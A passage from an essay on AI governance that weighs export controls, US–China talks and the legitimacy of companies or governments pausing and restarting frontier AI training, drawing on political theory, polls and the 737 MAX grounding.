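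Gan's formula also leaves out much of what makes overhang worrying. In the formula, the danger of a step depends on how far capability rises, and a faster rise means less time with each dangerous model, so a sudden jump after a pause can look safer than a gradual rise. This helps explain why a three-year pause by both countries reduces the probability of catastrophe to only 2.3 per cent in his simulation. The true risk would be higher if people need time to notice and correct mistakes at each stage.

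### Export controls

The United States tries to protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies can get around this by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China.

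On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a specified amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later rents them to such companies. Exporters separately need licences to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

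The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips would need more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A single data centre below the limit is therefore little use for frontier training. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might try to rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could run experiments that way but would struggle to combine the chips for one large training run.

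Export controls would slow a follower only modestly in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up. Halving its ability to copy adds 2.9 months. This suggests that better protection against theft and distillation would do more than tighter chip controls, though Gan doesn't compare what the two would cost. He also assumes that copying provides most of the follower's progress, so chip controls matter more if Chinese companies rely more on their own research than he assumes.

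Controls also affect the prospects for a joint pause. A follower with fewer chips would need longer to catch up in secret, giving the leader more time to respond. But China is unlikely to accept an agreement that locks in its disadvantage without getting something in return, and it may retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions.

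### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began formal talks on AI risks while this dispute was under way. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

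Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he hoped to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel would be useful during a pause, because inspectors will raise false alarms and each government would need to ask the other for an explanation quickly.

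Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

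Neither the United States nor China has announced any limit on AI training. Xi's remarks suggest that China may be open to some safety rules, but he has not offered to slow Chinese companies down. He also has a reason to favour talks while the United States is tightening its chip controls. The next sign of whether either position will change may come in December, when the two leaders are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

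### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario with a much stronger agreement, in which the United States and China commit in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and training takes place only in data centres that inspectors audit.

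Under Plan A, companies would have to publish all their AI research. This would make violations easier to spot and give companies less reason to pursue new capabilities, since their rivals would benefit too. It would also speed up copying. Faster copying would matter little while both countries obeyed the pause, but a country that broke the agreement could use everything the other had published.

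The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about a year from an American pause alone. It accepts that if the agreement collapsed, unused chips could become "dry tinder" and cause a very fast advance. To address this, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". As the name suggests, each country's chips would be at risk if the agreement broke down, so neither could count on using its stockpile. That might discourage cheating, but it could also make a false alarm much more dangerous, because a government that feared losing its chips would be under pressure to act first.

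Gan presents his model as a test that Plan A must pass. His 18.9 months isn't directly comparable to Plan A's five years, because his example starts the pause at a much lower capability level. But Plan A's response window would also shrink if chips kept accumulating. Negotiators would have to limit the number of chips, make monitoring much cheaper, or find a way to extend the window before 2035.

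## Who has the right to stop AI development and to restart it?

A company or government may have the power to stop AI development without having the right to, even if the pause would keep every rival from catching up. Political theorists call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that others should accept, including ones they think are wrong.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. Opinion polls measure only the belief, so neither public support for a pause nor opposition to it settles whether the pause is justified. A popular pause could still treat one company unfairly.

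### Where legitimacy comes from

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what citizens want, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process in between. Scharpf's scheme includes competence under output, but it helps to treat it separately here because nobody can see the results of a pause when it begins, so people have to judge whether those in charge know what they are doing.

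Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose officials citizens don't elect. They ask that an institution have the continuing consent of democratic states, commit no persistent serious injustice, and produce better results than any feasible alternative. They also count it against an institution if its conduct departs widely from its stated goals and procedures, or if it withholds information outsiders need to challenge it. An imperfect institution can meet this standard, which matters for AI because no perfect one will exist in time.

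| Source of legitimacy | A pause by one company | A pause ordered by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of those affected | Managers and owners decide, and the public has no vote | Citizens elect the government, but people abroad do not |
| Fair and open procedure | Usually private, with no appeal | Can include notice, reasons and a hearing, though emergency orders may skip them |
| Competence | Knows its own models best, but gains from a favourable reading of the evidence | Has intelligence agencies and weapons experts, but little access to the models |
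| Good results | Can reduce the danger from its own models only | Can slow the whole industry, so a mistake also affects the whole industry |

### Should companies decide?

A company can stop developing AI without anyone's permission. No law requires Anthropic to train another Claude model, and a customer who dislikes the delay can buy from someone else. A self-imposed pause restricts only the company itself, so it needs much less justification than a government order backed by fines or prison.

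Companies can also act sooner. OpenAI's emergency shutdown on 20 July came before any official could have studied the problem. Khan notes that the US government lacks the model access, methods and staff to evaluate frontier models on its own, although it could acquire them. Some politicians would leave the matter to the companies anyway. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, describes television interviews in which Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

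These arguments work well for stopping but much less well for restarting. A company that resumes dangerous work puts people at risk who never agreed to it, including people who have never used its products, and its shareholders can't consent for them.

Managers may also accept more risk than the public would. Suppose that restarting would be worth 10 units to the company and 20 to everyone else, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The company would lose only 50 of those, because it would go bankrupt. It gains from restarting as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. For society, the limit is 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the company's limit will be higher than society's whenever the company receives a larger share of the benefits than of the harm.

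Shareholders have not punished caution so far. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its pretraining delay and 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and both measures were short. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a critical Korean commentary, reports that Anthropic's listing documents show more than $100 billion of debt for computing and data centres. A company with that much debt can't go without new products for long.

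A company also chooses much of the evidence for its own decision. Under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its safety framework. Khan points out that the auditors would not check whether the company's public report was complete or whether the company had good reason to withhold parts of it.

OpenAI has said for years that companies should not decide alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an early statement in which Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted the limits on superintelligent systems set democratically. The June proposal, which Khan reproduces, said that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with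 governments and others to solve serious problems "before proceeding further".

Yet on 1 October OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on its own authority. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this gap between principle and practice counts against the company. OpenAI could fairly reply that no public body had the power to approve the restart.

### Should governments decide?

An elected government can claim a public mandate, and voters can remove it. It can apply the same rule to every company, so that careful companies don't lose business to less careful ones. It can also let companies appeal. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let officials block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article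 that cites Reuters for this.

Officials do not always use such powers for the public's benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves. Critics call it regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company for information or hope to work there later. The risk is unusually high in frontier AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

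Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's proposal, which would have CAISI develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. She warns that an agency that can revise its own standards is "continuously open to influence" by whichever party knows most about the technology. She also describes the audit and testing rules as a tollbooth for start-ups when they reach the frontier. How much the rules protect incumbents depends on the threshold at which they apply and on who pays for the audits and tests.

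Officials might also use a pause to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon had already threatened to use an emergency production law against Anthropic during a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The order may have been made in good faith, but outsiders could not tell whether it was a pretext.

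Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a method of attack would help attackers. A judge could examine the evidence in private, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does with requests for secret surveillance. That court usually hears only the government's side, which would be a poor way to decide on a pause. A company's lawyers could instead get security clearance and argue against the order without making the evidence public.

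The power to halt private AI could also make the government too strong, especially if its own agencies kept training models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Homeland Security secretary order AI products slowed, suspended or shut down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

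Le Pogam's objection is somewhat unfair to Amodei, whose June framework called for protection against political favouritism. His November plan would also require a defined administrative process before the government could block a model, according to a summary in Hot Air's otherwise hostile *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But the protection depends on that process, which nobody has yet defined.

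A pause also delays benefits. Amodei began as a biologist seeking treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and he expects AI to speed up that work. If a pause delays a treatment by a year, some patients will die who might have lived, but nobody will know which ones. Officials are much more likely to be blamed for a visible accident than for those deaths. In the earlier example, an official who expected full blame for a catastrophe but credit for only a tenth of the benefits would allow a restart only if the risk were below 0.3 per cent, a tenth of society's limit.

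People in other countries would share the danger if AI development continued and the losses if it stopped, but they would have no vote on the decision. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which here would mean nearly everyone alive. The United States could take smaller steps, such as consulting other governments before a long pause and keeping existing models available abroad.

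China's reaction to Amodei's first essay suggests how it would view a one-sided plan. Hot Air quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China had its own interests to defend, since Amodei supports export controls against it. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires only the consent of democratic states, so an agreement could meet it without China, but a global pause would not work without China.

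### David Sacks's case against the Amodei plan

The most persistent critic of Anthropic's proposals is David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said that Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. That October, it reports, he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

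When Amodei proposed pacing the frontier that same month, Sacks told him to "go ahead". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported his argument that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier and could slow down whenever they thought it necessary. He said they also had selfish reasons to do so, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable models. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), which agrees with him, reproduces his post. In it, he says the companies need neither a suspension of antitrust law nor an approval system that overrides product liability. He disputes METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He adds that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".

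Sacks expects a federal approval process to become a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and to delay models while China takes the lead. After the midterm elections, he also predicted that officials reviewing models would demand changes to the models' answers on disputed subjects, leading to a "surveillance and censorship state".

His most specific complaint is about a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October. It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks acknowledged that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But he estimates that today's frontier models are trained with about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.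 OhmyNews reports that he also argued that a start-up adapting an openly available model of that size might have to follow all the same rules.

Anthropic rejects the charge of capture and points to exemptions for smaller developers in laws it has supported. Amodei wrote in November that the rules Anthropic backs fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put the company's June framework into legal language because policymakers had asked what it might look like. The draft left out some newer ideas about pacing. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that a company circulates what it is asking for rather than its ideal law, but he thinks these terms were bad even as a compromise (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

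Sacks is right that the threshold is low. But that doesn't prove Anthropic wanted to hurt start-ups, because the EU chose the same number, and so did Sanders and Casar, who are not allies of the AI industry. Congress could fix the problem by adding a company-size test, as California did in SB 53, which applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks is also a venture capitalist who invests in technology start-ups, so he has his own interest in where the threshold is set.

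His advice to "go ahead" is harder to answer, and the two companies partly followed it. OpenAI paused within weeks, and Anthropic later delayed pretraining. A company can stop without a law, but it can't make Google stop, and Google is also at the frontier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last of them leads an index of coding agents.

Product liability, Sacks's preferred alternative, will soon be tested in Europe. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. This gives makers a reason to be careful before they sell a product, but a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred.

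Westover and Sheffield, who want stronger rules than Amodei does, also warned of regulatory capture, according to Common Dreams. Both they and Sacks could be right, because a badly written law could be too expensive for start-ups to follow and too weak to constrain Anthropic.

### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Most demands for a pause name a date or a safety condition, but this one also required public consent before restarting. It did not specify who would decide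 whether either condition had been met.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that most people would accept slower development:

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Whether to ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60 per cent in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Whether to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80 per cent for the rules, 9 per cent for speed |
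| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64 per cent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for limits on AI, so they had a reason to ask questions likely to produce support. The institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with those who would allow it once proven safe, and the two groups would disagree about whether development should ever restart. Few people would oppose the "proven safe" standard in a survey, but researchers may never be able to meet it.

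Gallup included a drawback, slower development, in its question but paired it with data security, which people value for reasons unrelated to a pause. In the same survey, nearly four in five Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Support would probably be much lower than 80 per cent if pollsters asked them to give up that lead for safety.

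Polls from 2023 offer some direct evidence of how wording affects support for a pause. YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it phrased the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 Americans in somewhat more neutral terms and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Supporters outnumbered opponents every time, but wording may affect whether they form a comfortable majority or a narrow one.

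According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Like the local votes on data centres, this shows that voters are interested in the subject but does not show that they support a pause.

Even a well-worded poll mostly records people's first impressions. A panel like the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could tell a government more about what people would accept after hearing both sides. The panel would still need to be independent of the companies and officials, since the scientists at Asilomar drew lasting criticism for choosing which risks to discuss.

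### Who should judge the restart?

Each company now decides for itself when to restart, as Anthropic will in January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it will judge that for itself too. Under Amodei's proposed law, a qualified agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and could block training until a company met them. He suggests CAISI for this role and would also let the agency extend the 60- to 90-day waiting period.

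One example of a public decision to restart comes from aviation. Authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the original certification work. It allowed flights again 20 months after the grounding, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and FAA pilots had tested it. European regulators did their own review and allowed flights about two months after the FAA, while China's regulator waited about a year after the FAA's decision.

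The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX was legitimate partly because nobody had to take Boeing's word that the repair worked, and because other countries could reach their own conclusions. Investigators also knew why the aircraft had crashed and could test the fix. A pause that followed an AI incident might work the same way, but one prompted by concern about future models would have no single fault to repair.

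Deciding whether to restart also requires both technical and political judgements. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to escape its controls, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. Altman seems to agree, since he wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Elected representatives should therefore set a limit on acceptable risk, and independent assessors should report whether a company is within it. An official who must publicly explain the decision could then sign the restart order.

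The assessors must be independent of the companies. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators without financial ties to the company they assess, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Those evaluators could still have social or professional ties of the kind Sacks complains about in METR's case. Khan suggests that government staff could do the work faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier companies. A mixed panel that includes critics the companies did not choose would be better protected against capture and political pressure.

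As evidence, a company could submit its full safety report to the regulator in confidence and publish a version without its trade secrets. The assessors should choose their own tests and confirm that repairs work, which METR and Redwood Research had not done when they reviewed OpenAI's systems. OpenAI concedes, in a passage quoted by Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, that interpreting shared safety standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". The assessors should therefore also publish their disagreements, so that the public can see whose judgement prevailed.

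Some conditions for ending a pause might never be met. For example, a company could not prove that it had solved loss of control as long as nobody agrees how to measure it. If a restart required scientific consensus, a small group of dissenters could block it indefinitely. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, which could report how far experts agree but has no authority to approve a restart.

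The law must also specify whether a pause ends or continues if officials do nothing. If a pause expires unless renewed, its supporters have to keep making their case, and companies may wait for the expiry date without doing the safety work. If a pause lasts until officials lift it, companies have a reason to meet the conditions, but officials have little reason to finish their review. In the US Senate, the choice also determines which side the filibuster helps, because a minority could use it to block either a renewal or a repeal.

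An expiry date does not guarantee a serious review. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress has also kept renewing its 2015 ban on considering trials with gene-edited embryos. Each renewal of an AI pause should therefore require new evidence, a published assessment and a recorded vote.

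With those requirements, a government order should lapse unless renewed, because it restricts companies that did not agree to it. The law could loosen the limits in stages after the order expires, so that a missed renewal vote would not immediately let every company train at full speed. A company's own pause restricts only that company, so it is more reasonable for the pause to continue until an outside assessor agrees that the company has met the conditions it published.
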